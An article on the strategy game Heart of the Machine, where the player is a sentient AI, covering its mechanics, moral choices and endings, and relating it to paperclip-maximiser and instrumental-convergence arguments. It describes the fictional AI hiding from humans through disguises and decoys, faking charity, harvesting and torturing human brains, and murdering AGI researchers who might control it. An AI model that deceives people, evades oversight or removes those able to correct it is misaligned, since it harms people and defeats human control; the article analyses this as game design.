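# Heart of the Machine: a strategy game in which the player is a newly emerged AI

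## The game and its rules

*Heart of the Machine* is a turn-based strategy and role-playing game for PC in which the player is the world's first sentient AI. The AI wakes in a worker android in an illegal laboratory, in a future city run by corporations. It must first decide whether to obey the people in the room, slip away or kill them. The Machine Intelligence, as the game calls this character, is one mind that can run many bodies at once. Over a long game, it grows from an android into a "pan-dimensional machine hyperintelligence" (Tarason, 2026, *Heart of the Machine's Kinship DLC Brings Greener Options*).

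The events after the laboratory depend on the version. In a demo that PCGamesN described shortly before release, the android escapes into a street with police close by and can talk to them, shoot at them or try to disappear into the crowd. Criminals who had planned to collect it then fight their way through. The cornered AI takes over the software of a huge tower, which scares everyone off and reveals its existence. Vorsiber, the city's most powerful corporation, which has smaller federated corporations under it, now wants the AI for its research department. Its curiosity explains why nobody shuts the AI down. By version 1.0, players could choose among five origin stories, according to Gaming Cypher's *Heart of the Machine 1.0 Review for Steam* (2026).

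Chris McElligott Park made the game, mostly alone, at Arcen Games, the North Carolina studio he founded. The publisher, Hooded Horse, released it in early access on 31 January 2025, according to the company's *Sci-Fi strategy RPG Heart of the Machine out now in early access* (2025). Customers could buy the unfinished game while Park continued to develop it in public. Version 1.0 followed on 6 March 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *93% positive reviews, 50% launch discount* (2026). The first expansion, Kinship, came out on 12 October 2026, the day Output Lag published *Heart of the Machine’s first DLC, Kinship, is out now* (2026).

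Arcen is best known for *AI War*, a series of real-time strategy games that began in 2009. Players command the remnants of humanity against AI opponents that already hold nearly the whole galaxy and send more forces against them with each system they capture. *Heart of the Machine* reverses these roles by making the player a small, half-hidden AI in a world that humans control.

Reviewers mostly classify the game as 4X, a strategy genre named for exploring, expanding, exploiting and exterminating, with Civilization as the familiar example. Park only partly accepts the label. He told PCGamesN that the game is equally a factory game, a colony simulation and several other things, and that its most unusual feature is having no set goal. He said he does not know whether the player has come to help humanity or to murder everyone.

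### A turn, step by step

The Machine Intelligence has to live among other people's buildings, whereas a Civilization player settles open land. Its territory is a network, the area within signal range of its own equipment. Steam Deck HQ's *Heart of the Machine (Early Access)* describes the first piece, a Network Tower, as the base of operations. Signal boosters, android launchers and flying factories then extend the signal. Some structures stand on free ground, while others go inside existing buildings, where robotic spiders convert part of the interior without the residents noticing.

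Roads and adjacency, the usual concerns of a city builder, matter little here, but location still does. According to Wand's *Heart of the Machine Review*, a player who puts every important structure in one district can lose them all to one later attack, so it is safer to scatter them. The review adds that sites near the city centre or a military base can bring stiffer resistance, while the outskirts often hold the same materials and information at less risk.

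Once a network is in place, the player starts a turn by looking over the map through overlays called lenses. One shows what a given unit could do nearby. Another marks places where a qualified android can investigate a technology. A third marks places for "contemplations", where the AI thinks about something and may open a side quest or come closer to an ending.

The player builds or steals androids and vehicles, or spreads the AI's mind into existing machines, and all of these bodies are the same character. Each takes a number of points to run, and the total has to stay under a cap. The player can exceed the cap for a while, but no unit will move until the player scraps some or puts them to sleep. Losing a body is a minor setback, since the player only needs materials for a new one and temporarily loses sight of the part of the city it was in. Weapons and equipment are assigned to a whole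 class of unit at once, so a replacement is already equipped when it is built.

Almost everything a unit does, including moving, uses one action point and one unit of mental energy. Each unit has its own action points. Mental energy, which represents the AI's processing power, is a pool that all the player's units share each turn. According to Wand's review, each unit can spend up to three action points a turn at the start, and the shared pool holds nine mental energy.

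Fraser Brown, who played a demo for PC Gamer's *Heart of the Machine is the most exciting thing happening*, could field four robots at first. Four androids with three action points each could act 12 times, but nine mental energy allows only nine actions, so three action points always go unused. The player can use all the action points of three androids and leave the fourth idle, or give one android three actions and the rest two each. A fifth android would raise the total to 15 action points, but the player could still take only nine actions. Extra androids therefore let the player be in more places and serve as spares, but they don't increase the number of actions.

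Game8's *Heart of the Machine Review [Early Access]* describes minutes of confusion over why androids with action points left would not move, before the reviewer found the shared pool of mental energy in the handbook. Some units can convert mental energy into additional action points, which lets one unit do more in a turn but uses the scarcer resource to gain the more plentiful one. Launching a new body normally draws on the pool too, so replacing lost androids leaves less mental energy for other actions.

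Long tasks reduce the shortage. In Wand's example, an android that researches religion goes offline for three or four turns. If one of the four androids is away on such a task, the other three have nine action points in total, which is exactly what the pool can cover.

Fights take place on the same map, at street level. Rooftops give bonuses for height and flanking, and heavily armoured targets require armour-piercing ammunition. Units can also subdue people without killing them, demoralise them until they retreat, or terrify them. The player can try to win over some opponents in a debate, which has its own rules. According to PC Gamer's *Heart of the Machine is Crusader Kings for speculative sci-fi nerds*, everyone else seems to act at once when the player ends the turn, and the player has to read a combat log to make sense of the burst of explosions and damage numbers. The units' points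 then refill for the next turn.

### Discovery, disguise and deterrence

In *Heart of the Machine*, new research comes from what the player has found, tried or suffered, through a system called inspiration. Most 4X games instead use a technology tree, a fixed chart on which each invention unlocks the next. In his demo, Brown sent a robot into a base to study a water filtration design, and the guards destroyed it in one turn. The combat robots he had posted around the base lasted one turn longer. That defeat let him develop ammunition that pierces power armour. The ammunition needed tungsten, which he did not have, so he had to steal some and build somewhere to store it.

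The AI can hide because people in this city rarely pay attention to robots. But a robot seen doing something suspicious or criminal is labeled "defective" and becomes a target. All of Brown's robots had the label by the time of the robbery, so they needed disguises. He dismantled other robots and took their identities to give his own a clean record, then dressed his combat units in military gear and walked them into a warehouse. A few turns later he had ammunition that worked against the largest mechs.

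Another player of the early-access version got military equipment in a different way. Stealing weapons from gangs had brought reprisals and cost him several androids, so he had a robot scan an armoured trooper at a private military company's base, which let him build a robot that looked like one. That robot entered a base and stole an officer's credentials, which gave the player access to a black-market dealer. He paid the dealer with money that another android had spent a day skimming from bank accounts. The game required none of these steps, and a fixed technology tree would have left little room for them.

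Disguise protects a robot on the move. Buildings need deterrence, because they cannot be moved when bolder projects attract attention. The player stations robots around a site until it becomes too dangerous for humans to investigate. Factories make these guards separately from the androids the player commands. The guards stay at their posts, and the player can only choose where they stand, so a large garrison adds little work to a turn.

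Park extends this idea by dividing the player's forces into "elite" units, which have more capabilities, and "bulk" units, which act on the player's behalf. He told PCGamesN that this was an answer to a known fault of 4X games, which slow down in the late game as the player's empire grows. The division also fits the limit of nine actions a turn, since the Machine Intelligence cannot personally direct a large army and has to delegate.

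### Becoming more intelligent

The Machine Intelligence needs processing power to grow. Gathering it raises the AI's intelligence class, the level of its mind. Server farms supply the power at first. Later the player can draw on living matter, including human brains, for added power, a resource called neural expansion. One source of it is the Torment Vessel, a machine that holds a person in virtual suffering. A group of these vessels forms the game's torment nexus.

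Leana Hafer, who reviewed version 1.0 for PC Gamer, calls growing smarter the ultimate goal of the game, which is hard to reconcile with Park's statement that there is no goal. Hafer is right that players spend their time growing smarter, since higher classes open options that lower ones lack, but intelligence is still a means to ends that the player chooses.

The game measures progress by story chapter as well as by intelligence class. A prologue and chapter one teach the rules. Chapter two offers more choices and chapter three introduces time travel, according to Park's launch text, which T0@st reposted on TechPowerUp. By version 1.0 there were five chapters, as Turn Based Lovers' *Grand Strategy Heart of the Machine Is ready to Reach The 1.0* reported.

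The largest change comes at class 4, when the AI becomes able to perceive itself in five dimensions and gains access to other timelines. A timeline is one run of the game in one generated city. Each new timeline starts from the moment of awakening in a newly generated city, and what happens in one can affect the player's others. Park's Update 39, from the early-access period, made eleven pieces of equipment and kinds of structure permanently available in every timeline once a player reaches class 7, according to the update notes reproduced on SteamDB. Previously, players had to find them or meet special conditions in each city.

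### The dooms

Every timeline has scheduled catastrophes, called dooms, about every 100 turns. Hafer's examples range from the killing of a useful character, whose services the player then loses for good, to a deadly virus that spreads through the population. The final doom comes at turn 1,000 by default and leaves the whole city in ruins, though the player can keep playing in what is left.

A player can postpone the end, but preventing it is harder. Hafer had not managed it after more than 50 hours and thought it would certainly take several timelines. She seldom felt rushed by the deadline, because 1,000 turns is a long time and she usually wanted a new city well before then.

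Park seems to have seen the same thing in other players. During early access he added a second, faster and harsher set of dooms, with new factions that include nations based in space. According to Allen (2026), in *Belong, Build, Become*, Kinship adds another set, "The Fracturing", in which class conflict, gang warfare and religious tension pull the city apart.

### What passes between timelines

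Players don't have to repeat the first hours in full when they start a second timeline, because certain upgrades are permanent and they can often skip parts of the story they have already seen. Much of this depends on a resource called Daring, which players earn by playing at higher difficulty and by reaching side goals and the harder main goals. For a long time they had nothing to spend Daring on, until Update 39 gave it three uses.

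The first, Auto-Explore, gives the player the rewards of sites already explored in an earlier timeline. Shortcuts do the same for sixteen early projects and contemplations, and in a few cases allow combinations that would otherwise be impossible in a single timeline. The third use is a shop for upgrades that exist nowhere else. Park considers the Mind Annex, which gives more mental energy or more troops, its best bargain. A player can buy it four times in each timeline, for 2, 5, 11 and then 17 Daring. The steep price makes sense because mental energy limits everything a player can do in a turn, and the Mind Annex can raise it directly.

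The same update gave every later timeline a setup phase. Until the player chooses to end it, the dooms do not start, buildings go up instantly, key materials stay plentiful and launching units uses no mental energy. The player can build a working network in a few minutes and move on to what is new.

New timelines start from the End of Time, where each occupies a rock outcrop or, for advanced players, a ziggurat. Every site has a list of "crossovers" that will apply to a timeline the player creates there. Hafer probably means these when she writes that good and bad events can bleed from one timeline into another. Ziggurats automatically receive all the crossovers that have no drawback, and shortcuts that a player has bought often enough become free on them. One achievement listed on the Epic Games Store goes to players who find the End of Time in partnership with another intelligence and return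 to compare notes.

Accounts of the time travel conflict, including Park's own. He told Garst (2025), in *Heart of the Machine lets you rule the world (or destroy it)*, that nobody in the game can really go back in time. He said the AI travels only forward and can send back only information, in the form of notes that help with critical decisions. But in the launch text, a few days before Garst's article, Park wrote that from chapter three the player can send information "and in some cases units" backwards or forwards. Hafer writes of travelling between timelines.

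Most of this is consistent if one separates the time in a city from what the AI knows. Turns run forward within a city, and none of these accounts describes the AI rewinding from turn 600 to turn 500. But the AI can enter another city at the moment of awakening and use what it learned in the first. If an assassin kills someone useful in one timeline, the AI knows in the next that the attempt may come and can prevent it and its consequences. The AI in the second city effectively has information from the future. To the player this looks like time travel, which is how reviewers describe it. Units are an exception, so Park's remark to Garst is only a rule of thumb.

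Park changed how the game remembers choices from past timelines, according to update notes on SteamDB. If a player makes a choice, reloads an old save file and chooses again, the game no longer treats the abandoned attempt as a memory from another timeline.

The game has no losing condition and no game-over screen. As Park told Garst, "You can't lose—but that doesn't mean you're going to win." If an android is destroyed, the AI still has many other bodies. The player can still use the city after the final doom, and an AI that dies in one timeline wakes in another with the memory of its death. A failure uses up turns and materials, but it may teach the player something, as Brown's did. Winning is harder to define because the player chooses the aim, and some aims, such as preventing the final doom, may take several cities to reach. Players who want more resistance can limit the number of turns,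 raise the difficulty or choose Misery Mode, a late addition with its own currency, Misery, that pays for destroying other timelines.

Park wrote in the announcement that appears in RPG Site's *Heart of the Machine full release appears on PC via Steam* (2026) that the text of version 1.0 is about as long as two novels. By his figures, reaching one of the main endings takes 25 to 40 hours, seeing everything once on normal difficulty takes about 90, and completing the game to 100 per cent takes at least 175. In the early-access version, an average player needed 15 to 20 hours to reach chapter three, where the time travel begins. If that pace still holds, this is about halfway to a first ending. Kinship adds three more endings and over a dozen new goals, according to Saving Content's *Find a place to belong in Kinship, the first DLC* (2026). Park did not design the game for endless play, and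 he wrote that he does not expect anyone to spend 1,000 hours on it.

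## What the machine can do to and for people

The AI's first decision is how to treat the people in the laboratory where it wakes. Players earn the achievement "Overly Compliant" if they ignore the AI's misgivings and do what the humans ask, "Calm Awakening" if they spare everyone, and "Hello World" if they choose murder.

The Epic Games Store lists 284 achievements for the base game, with a sentence or two on how to earn each one. Every achievement named below comes from that list. It is also the broadest evidence of what the game allows, because each review covers only the paths its writer took. But many of the descriptions are jokes, and they show that an act is possible without explaining how it happens.

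An AI that spares the humans may still harm other machine minds. Dominic Tarason, who previewed the early-access version for PC Gamer, waited, slipped out and began copying himself into other android bodies. Some of those bodies evidently had minds already, because the game awards "Highest Respect" to players who finish the prologue without overwriting another android's consciousness. The AI can also lose part of itself. Players earn "Divorce" by pushing an android so far past its breaking point that it leaves the collective.

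### The camp outside the base

The early story about homeless people shows how one decision leads to the next. Tarason had built his mainframe in a thinly populated part of the city, where people living in tents stood in the way of expansion. He could have cleared them out with flamethrowers, but he built them free housing instead, mainly to get the land, and ended up caring for 5,000 people. Fraser Brown made the same choice in his demo when he found people camped outside his hidden headquarters, but he did so because burning them out seemed "too evil even for a rogue AI".

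The new tenants needed water and food. Brown had tried to study a water filtration system for them, but failed. He then raided a farm and started cloning meat. For other necessities, he infiltrated businesses and made them work for him instead of their corporate owners. Security forces were likely to investigate, so he stationed robots around what he had taken. His charity had led him to robbery and secret control of companies, but it had also made him much more powerful by giving him factories and guards that a player would have wanted anyway.

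According to Wand, the AI can also reduce suspicion of its other activities by faking philanthropy or providing shelters with filtered water and food. Leana Hafer, writing in PC Gamer, took a more violent approach, sending combat androids to kill slumlords and moving their tenants into free public housing.

The achievement "Angel Of The Slums" requires the player to resettle more than a million people without anyone dying of exposure, which implies that careless rehousing can kill. A smaller achievement, "Did You Really, Though?", sarcastically congratulates players on having "solved homelessness". Before a fix described in SteamDB's *Update 25 Changelog*, a bug caused the "Solve Homelessness" project to complete instantly for players who had never built any housing.

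### Human minds as processing power

The main moral trade-off in the rules concerns the brains of the people the AI shelters, employs or captures. Server farms can supply the processing power the AI needs, but Hafer found that it eventually becomes more efficient to connect thousands of human brains to a virtual world and take a share of their neural power, "voluntarily or otherwise". The methods differ in how much the people have agreed to.

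Virtual reality is the most consensual thing the AI can do to people. Some visit for the day, and one achievement marks 100 million hours (more than 11,000 years) of voluntary use. Others move in, and a player can build a virtual world with over a quarter of a million inhabitants. The AI can offer them a petting zoo, meditation areas and fantasy adventures with dragons, according to SteamDB's *Update 41 Changelog*. The inhabitants' brain waves yield two resources, Calm and Exhilaration, which the AI can spend on better computing, armour and extra mental energy.

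The visitors chose to enter, but they did not agree to everything that happens to them afterwards. The same notes include an option to record their vices and turn the recordings into a weapon that stuns people. A player whose business is struggling can also add nicotine to keep customers addicted.

Working with a criminal syndicate, the player sells bionic brain implants to the wealthy and draws neural expansion from them through hidden backdoors. The achievement for this, "Dangerous Toys", requires at least two million units. The customers agreed to an implant and may never notice the theft. But the backdoor also lets the AI kill them, and a player who uses it to cause aneurysms in at least half a million people at once earns the achievement "Pull The Lever".

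In forced extraction, the player takes people's brains without consent, either by sending drones or, from intelligence class 4, by building a Brain Harvester that automates the work. "Keen Business Sense" marks the removal of 100,000 brains by machine. In its description, suffering on this scale is "just business", a loophole the AI has learned from humans.

The brains go into biological mainframes, where they rot. According to SteamDB, Update 25 cut the output of a mainframe with rotted minds from 5 per cent of its capacity, or 2,404 units of neural expansion, to 3 per cent, or 1,442. Full capacity would therefore be about 48,000 units. The update also stopped players who had already seen the brains decay from collecting a few turns of high output before the rot set in. Extraction wastes nearly all of what it takes, although the automated harvester partly compensates by collecting more brains.

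Torment Vessels keep their victims alive. They produce neural expansion along with a third emotional resource, Fear. The rules in the SteamDB notes for Update 41 let a player adjust the suffering quite finely:

- Rooms of Reprieve halve the production of Fear, while the neural expansion from each vessel gradually doubles.
- Virtual Tormentors, AI agents that harass the occupants, raise the production of Fear, but some people die of the stress.
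- Low Visibility Mode suppresses the part of the brain that produces fear, though the pain remains. The vessels then need no guards and yield no Fear.
- Liquefaction turns canned protein into a liquid feed. The notes describe it as liquefying the dead to feed the living.

A player who wants only intelligence does better by giving the victims some relief. Cruelty helps a player who wants Fear, which the AI can convert into stronger attacks, better hacking and weapons that cause panic.

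The voluntary world can also match some of the benefits of torment, so even an ambitious AI does not have to torture anyone for extra mental energy. Calm and Exhilaration can each provide one extra point of mental energy a turn, as Fear can. Both systems also have an emergency option that restores the whole pool at once. In the voluntary world, this uses up a lot of Calm and Exhilaration and stops the AI from gaining either for 20 turns. With the vessels, it uses up Fear and kills many of the people inside.

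The AI can get neural expansion from clusters of computing fungus as well as from human brains, and players who generate more than ten million from fungus earn the achievement "Metropolitan Mind". Giving some humans direct access to the AI's own mind earns "I'm Sure This Will Never Backfire". Two other achievements involve an "unfortunate incident" with a Neural Bridge, after which the AI either improves the security or destroys the bridge and kills those responsible.

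### The torment nexus joke

The torment nexus takes its name from a joke that the writer Alex Blechman posted on Twitter on 8 November 2021. In it, a science-fiction author says the Torment Nexus was meant as a cautionary tale, and a technology company then announces that it has built the Torment Nexus from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*. The joke became a common way to mock companies that treat warnings in fiction as product plans.

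The achievement for building the nexus is called "November 8th, 2021", and its description begins with "At long last", like the company's announcement. Hafer repeats the joke in her review with a slightly different title for the imaginary novel. In the game, the player takes the company's place, knows what the nexus is, and would find it hard to build by accident.

### Government, worship, business and war

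The AI can also use people by governing them, without touching their brains. The game calls open rule by the AI a cyberocracy. A small one begins when six cells of the city map leave Vorsiber to join the player. Its subjects bring problems called Cybercratic Issues, which a patient player can reduce to zero. One achievement marks the end of a famine through food independence. Another description calls the AI a nanny to its "livestock", so the AI can govern well without much respect for its subjects.

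Religion gives the player a less formal kind of power. Members of the machine cult gather resources and carry out tasks, and the player can use the cult as leverage to turn one of Vorsiber's federated corporations into a puppet and end a civil war between the corporations. One way to complete a goal called "War Cult" is to depress enemy troops excessively, which the player can do merely by existing.

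Shell companies let the AI act as an ordinary employer. The player can hire every kind of scientist but must first find the money. One way is to wiretap a large part of the working class and steal their funds. Another is to blackmail a company president into making the AI a trillionaire over time. A later fine of 500 trillion, about 3 per cent of the 16 quadrillion brought in by the AI's exploits, is an acceptable cost according to the achievement's description. The player can also collapse the economy by giving away enough money, in the manner of Robin Hood.

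The player can wage war on almost any scale. They can release thousands of raptors or giant spiders into the city, start World War 4, or kill more than 136 million civilians with nuclear weapons in one timeline. "Population Zero" requires only that the civilian population reach zero "by any means". Another achievement, "One Apocalypse For Another", goes to players who avert the apocalypse by starting World War 4, which appears to be a way to prevent the final doom that Hafer could not.

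The city responds unevenly to killing. If the player murders enough wealthy commuters, the rest hide, work from home and disguise themselves. If the victims are working-class commuters, someone takes revenge by bombing the AI's network tower. The authorities care much less. Park told Garst that he had to design "the evilest society I could come up with", one that would respond to a destroyed nuclear plant and hundreds of thousands of deaths by promising to look into it. This makes opposing Vorsiber easy to justify, and also gives the player an excuse for nearly anything.

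### How the game judges

*Heart of the Machine* counts murders separately from combat kills, but it has no single score for good and evil. "Budding Pacifist" requires finishing the prologue and chapter one without murder. "Practiced Pacifist" also forbids combat kills in chapter one, and "Master Pacifist" extends that rule to any goal in the third and highest tier.

Many individual goals have a no-murder variant. Players can escape the city, run the virtual reality business or establish the cyberocracy without murdering anyone, and most of the achievements for doing so have "compassion" or "compassionate" in the title. Players earn "That Doesn't Make It Better!" for completing the torment nexus without murdering anyone.

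That title is the clearest moral judgement in the list because it rejects the murder count, which the other goals use as their measure. A rule against murder doesn't cover imprisonment or pain, and a nexus works by keeping people alive. If goodness were measured by the murder count, a torturer who kept every victim alive would rank above a player who killed one guard during a rescue.

Other descriptions are less consistent. Killing ten thousand people in open combat earns "Wrong Side Of History", whose description excuses the killing on the grounds that the dead were supporting a corrupt society. Killing 21 mech pilots after they have ejected is described as a war crime, followed by "but don't worry". It is often hard to tell whether such lines express the game's judgement or the AI's opinion of itself. Consequences inside the story are easier to interpret. For instance, a player who tries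 hard enough to kill a group of traumatised teenagers loses the support of activist allies, even though the teenagers escape.

The game deliberately delays some consequences. Park told PCGamesN that Civilization players know pollution is bad but industrialise relentlessly anyway. He wanted every action in his own game to affect someone, though players may not notice for quite some time. He hopes that discovering what they have been doing will influence how they approach the same paths later. Moving between timelines suits this aim, since a player can face the same choice again knowing what it led to.

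The achievement "Fallow Reversal" is an example, though Park did not mention it in the interview. The player breeds a new pollinator queen to help humans through a pollinator shortage. The description then includes a reminder, in capitals, that the player caused the shortage, and adds "How nice of you."

Park had the same concern when he first thought of the game. He told PCGamesN that part of the idea came from the farming game *Stardew Valley*, where the land seems to be the farmer's to clear although animals lived there first. He wondered what would happen if a human city were the untamed nature and an AI were the farmer. Buildings might then be trees to cut for lumber. In this comparison, the people in tents are like the animals that lived on the land, and an AI can destroy their home without hating them.

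### The endings

Park's announcement of version 1.0, which RPG Site published, describes two major ending scenarios with six variants between them. One is about committing "ALL the war crimes" and has the hardest combat in the game. The other is a construction sandbox with very little fighting, and it resolves many of the earlier stories.

The achievements on the Epic Games Store name seven ways to "win the game". Park does not list his six variants in the announcement, so any attempt to match the two would be guesswork. The seven are:

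- "A Utopia Doesn't Involve Me": a shining civilisation that does not come at the expense of the AI's own happiness.
- "Peace And Rest For The Redeemed": a utopia that includes the city's former prisoners. The route takes its name from Fólkvangr, a field of the dead in Norse myth.
- "Corpse Shore": a utopia built on the backs of prisoners whom Vorsiber murdered. This route is called Nástrǫnd, after a place of punishment in the Norse afterlife.
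- "My Hobbies Are None Of Your Concern": a utopia alongside a nexus of Torment Vessels. The name of the route is Tartarus, the Greek underworld's place of punishment.
- "Couldn't Let Go": a smaller utopia and revenge, in place of a wider utopia.
- "Some New Foolishness In Siberia": the formation of a Siberian Defense League.
- "I'll Kill You Later": the murder of everyone in the city, with what remains of Vorsiber left for another day.

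Five of the seven endings involve a utopia or something close to it, but only some of these are good for everyone. The Tartarus route is the clearest example of one that isn't, because the people in the utopia live well while others suffer in the machines. The game counts this as a win, but players must decide for themselves whether it is one. The first ending is unusually inclusive, because it treats the AI's happiness as part of a good outcome.

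Epic gives 25 experience points for six of these endings and only 5 for murdering everyone. This fits what Park told Garst early in the game's public development. He said that a perfect society is very difficult to make and that players usually kill everyone because "that's easier."

Kinship adds three endings and new stories about ecology, religion, crime and transcendence, according to the press release that Saving Content reproduced. Allen says the AI can guide or oppose new spiritual movements, work with or against crime syndicates, and merge its consciousness with others. Players can also turn the whole city into a forest. According to Output Lag, the publisher describes this as a paradise for uplifted animals, which the AI has raised to human-like intelligence.

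The forest raises the question of whose good the AI is serving. To Tarason, Kinship seems aimed at players who have doubts about humanity but see potential in other species. The base game already let players uplift cats and dogs. It also awards "Reigning Cats And Dogs" to a player who has put every human in the city into the torment nexus and left everything else to the animals.

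## How the game treats the alignment of an AI

Alignment is the problem of making an AI's goals and conduct fit what people want, or ought to want. Solving it requires deciding whose wishes count and then getting a machine to act on them. *Heart of the Machine* has plenty of material about whose wishes count but almost none about how a machine comes to act on them, because of a choice that Park explained to Garst by saying, "We know it's sentient because it's you, the player."

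### Where the machine's values come from

Park was talking about sentience, but his answer also means that the AI's values come from the player. He came close to saying so in the same interview, when he described the ultimate goal as finding a purpose and said it comes down to "who you are as a person, fundamentally". A player who recoils from cruelty passes that reaction on to the machine, so nobody in the story has to build it in. Engineers working on a real system have no player to supply its values. On this interpretation of Park's remark, the game skips their problem, though he did not draw that conclusion himself.

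Park's statement that the game has no goal is not quite right. In the launch text that T0@st reposted, he counted 12 main "goal-states" from chapter two onward and two side goals, many of them with several routes. Players don't have to pursue any particular one, but they do choose from goals that Park wrote. They also choose from origin stories in version 1.0. According to Gaming Cypher, each gives the AI a personality and circumstances before play begins. This is the closest the game comes to a designer shaping a machine's character, although the player makes the choice. Park also deliberately avoided locking players into being a hero or a villain, according to the episode notes of Critical Moves Podcast's *Heart of the Machine 1.0*.

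People also do things in a game that they would never do outside it. Park told PCGamesN that some players follow a story that resonates with them, while others think an idea sounds crazy and wonder whether they can do it. Leana Hafer wrote in PC Gamer that being able to start again in a new timeline made her willing to try stealing brains with drones or exterminating everyone, just to see what would happen. The player therefore brings human values to the machine but also knows that nobody real will get hurt, which probably explains much of the killing.

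### The city as untamed land

Park describes a colder sort of mind when he compares the game to *Stardew Valley*, with the AI as the farmer and the city as wild land. In his interview with PCGamesN, he extended the comparison to military bases, which might be monster nests with rare loot inside, and described the city as nature "that nobody of importance is using". The word "importance" implies that the residents don't count.

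This is close to a well-known argument that an AI could harm people through indifference. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paper clips, and which turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paper-clip factories. This "paperclip maximiser" has no hostility towards anyone. A Vice article about *Universal Paperclips*, a game in which the player is an AI that makes paper clips, quotes Bostrom on two reasons such a machine would have to harm people: they might switch it off, and their bodies contain atoms it could use.

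The comparison works less well during play. Park's observation is striking because most *Stardew Valley* players probably never think about what lived in the field. *Heart of the Machine* players can hardly overlook the people in the tents, and both previewers who described meeting them ended up building houses. An Epic Games Store achievement, "Maximum Apathy", goes to players who tell a vigilante how little humans matter to them. According to its description, neither the AI nor the vigilante is sure that this was the whole truth, a doubt Bostrom's machine would not have.

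The game may come closer to real indifference in its economy. Once it represents thousands of people as a number for neural expansion, a busy player can go many turns without thinking about any of them.

### Do kind and cruel players need the same things?

Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued more generally in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means. More resources and intelligence make almost any goal easier to reach, while being switched off or reprogrammed makes it very hard to reach. Writers on AI now call this instrumental convergence. It implies that a benevolent machine and a murderous one could look alike for quite a while, because both would be gathering power.

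The rules of *Heart of the Machine* mostly fit the prediction. Kind players need processing power as much as cruel ones do, and in one early build this caused them a problem. In July 2024 the tester kenken244 (2024) pointed out in *The Brain harvesting contemplation should remind the player that they can adjust* that players had to raise their intelligence class to advance the story. Most would aim for class 3 and then discover that reaching it required harvesting brains. Players could lower their target to class 2 at any time, but kenken244 had not realised this and worried that the game would force them to do evil things. Five days later Park had rewritten the text to urge players to accept class 2 for now. A player with scruples could carry on but would stay less intelligent than one without them. The voluntary virtual world and the computing fungus in later versions make this disadvantage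 easier to avoid.

Kind players also need several bodies, because a single android cannot build housing, guard a water supply and look for new technology at the same time. They need defences as well, and even Fraser Brown, who provided free housing, ended up with robots on guard duty.

The game is a little less strict about secrecy. A player can get by without hiding everything, although even a charitable AI has to hide something once its robots start stealing. About a third of players on the Epic Games Store have built a decoy tower to distract the humans from the real source of their network. But 9 per cent have waited for a criminal syndicate's lawyers to get proper permits for the tower, and 3 per cent have published a hostile manifesto about their plans for humanity, which the description calls moronic.

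This supports Omohundro less than it seems to. A peaceful player of Civilization also needs production, territory and an army, so much of the convergence may come from the genre. Park also left out or softened some of the pressures that Omohundro described. An AI that dies in one timeline wakes in another, so it has less reason to fear being switched off. Omohundro expected a machine to protect its goals from change, but a player can easily switch from pursuing utopia to pursuing revenge.

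*Universal Paperclips* is a cleaner demonstration because it gives the player one pointless goal, and everything else follows from it. A Vice writer who connects the game with Omohundro's idea describes feeling slightly scared while cackling at its audacity. The machinery eventually grows so vast that it is almost impossible to control, and earlier optimising gets in the way of further optimising. The advantage of *Heart of the Machine* is that a player can pursue opposite goals in different cities and notice how similar the first hundred turns are.

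### Paper clips, obsessions and brain surgery

Park uses the paper-clip story for a joke. Players earn the achievement "Panic Attack" if the AI has a nervous breakdown while "optimizing paper-clips", and about 5 per cent of players on the Epic Games Store have it. It is unclear from the one-line description what the AI was making or what causes the breakdown. The joke reverses Bostrom's example, because his maximiser is dangerous precisely in that it never breaks down, tires of its goal or sees anything wrong with it.

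The game has other material on obsessions, which may or may not belong to the same storyline. According to the notes for Update 3 on SteamDB, an AI with an obsession in chapter two or later can perform brain surgery on itself to end the obsession. The player must sacrifice a whole line of units and receives some strategic resources in return. Alternatively, the AI can live with the obsession and design industrial "microbuilder" factories, which make everything about four times faster and remain highly useful afterwards. An achievement for satisfying an "artificially-induced obsession" suggests that someone or something can plant one in the AI, though its description doesn't specify who or what.

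Omohundro expected an AI to resist having its goals changed. Surgery of this kind can fit his argument, despite seeming to contradict it, if one treats the obsession as an outside interference with the player's goals. The player never chose it, and removing it protects whatever the player wanted before. A true maximiser could not make that distinction, because the obsession would be its only goal. The factories fit his argument more directly, because a machine that serves one narrow obsession ends up with industrial capacity that it can use for anything.

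Players once had no way to foresee some consequences of self-surgery. A project called "Spread The Word" depended on an android type called Predator, and players who had performed certain kinds of surgery could not proceed. Park rewrote the project around Sledge, a unit that every player has by then, according to other update notes on SteamDB. The change was sensible for a game, but it removed a fair illustration of why altering one's own mind is risky, since the loss may only show up much later.

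A smaller achievement, "Perish The Thought", describes an AI that has an angry thought about releasing giant spiders across the city and promptly decides to stop having it. It is unclear from the description whether the AI edits its mind or just calms down.

### Rivals, copies and other minds

The AI can murder all 42 of the city's prominent researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. The achievement for this is called "Sorry, Dr. Dyson", after the engineer in *Terminator 2* whom a human tries to kill because his work leads to a murderous AI. The achievement's description on the Epic Games Store gives no motive, but the killings could be interpreted as an example of instrumental convergence, since these researchers are the people most likely to build a rival AI or work out how to control the existing one.

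*Murdering AGI Researchers doesn't mark the unit as defective* (mblazewicz, 2024), a bug report on a pre-release build, describes how the killings worked. Players used a map overlay called Street Sense to find opportunities, including a chance to catch the researchers going home. Hostile units appeared after each attack, but the attacking unit never received the "defective" label, so the response team ignored it. The tester thought this made little sense.

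The AI's treatment of other machines raises the same question of who counts. About 17 per cent of players on the Epic Games Store have "Highest Respect", the achievement for overwriting no other android's mind in the prologue. The title implies that an overwritten android loses something, but the description does not explain what overwriting involves, including whether the android resists or whether any of it survives. In Park's farming idea, the android would be another animal in the field, but one of the AI's own kind.

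The description of "Divorce", the achievement for driving an android out of the collective, is just as short and leaves open whether the android becomes an enemy. An android that can leave is a problem for an AI that relies on copies. In Omohundro's argument, copying is attractive because every copy would work for the same goal, but an android that can leave must have come to want something of its own. Another achievement is for killing at least 42 "Disconnected Parts" that were hopelessly trying to gather around the source of the network. These may be lost pieces of the AI, and according to the description they are now at peace.

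Giving humans direct access to the AI's mind probably backfires, although the title of the achievement for doing so suggests otherwise. About 6 per cent of players have granted this access, 3 per cent have made the Neural Bridge more secure after its "unfortunate incident", and 2 per cent have destroyed the bridge. These figures are consistent with a single storyline, but the achievements' descriptions do not connect the bridge with the access.

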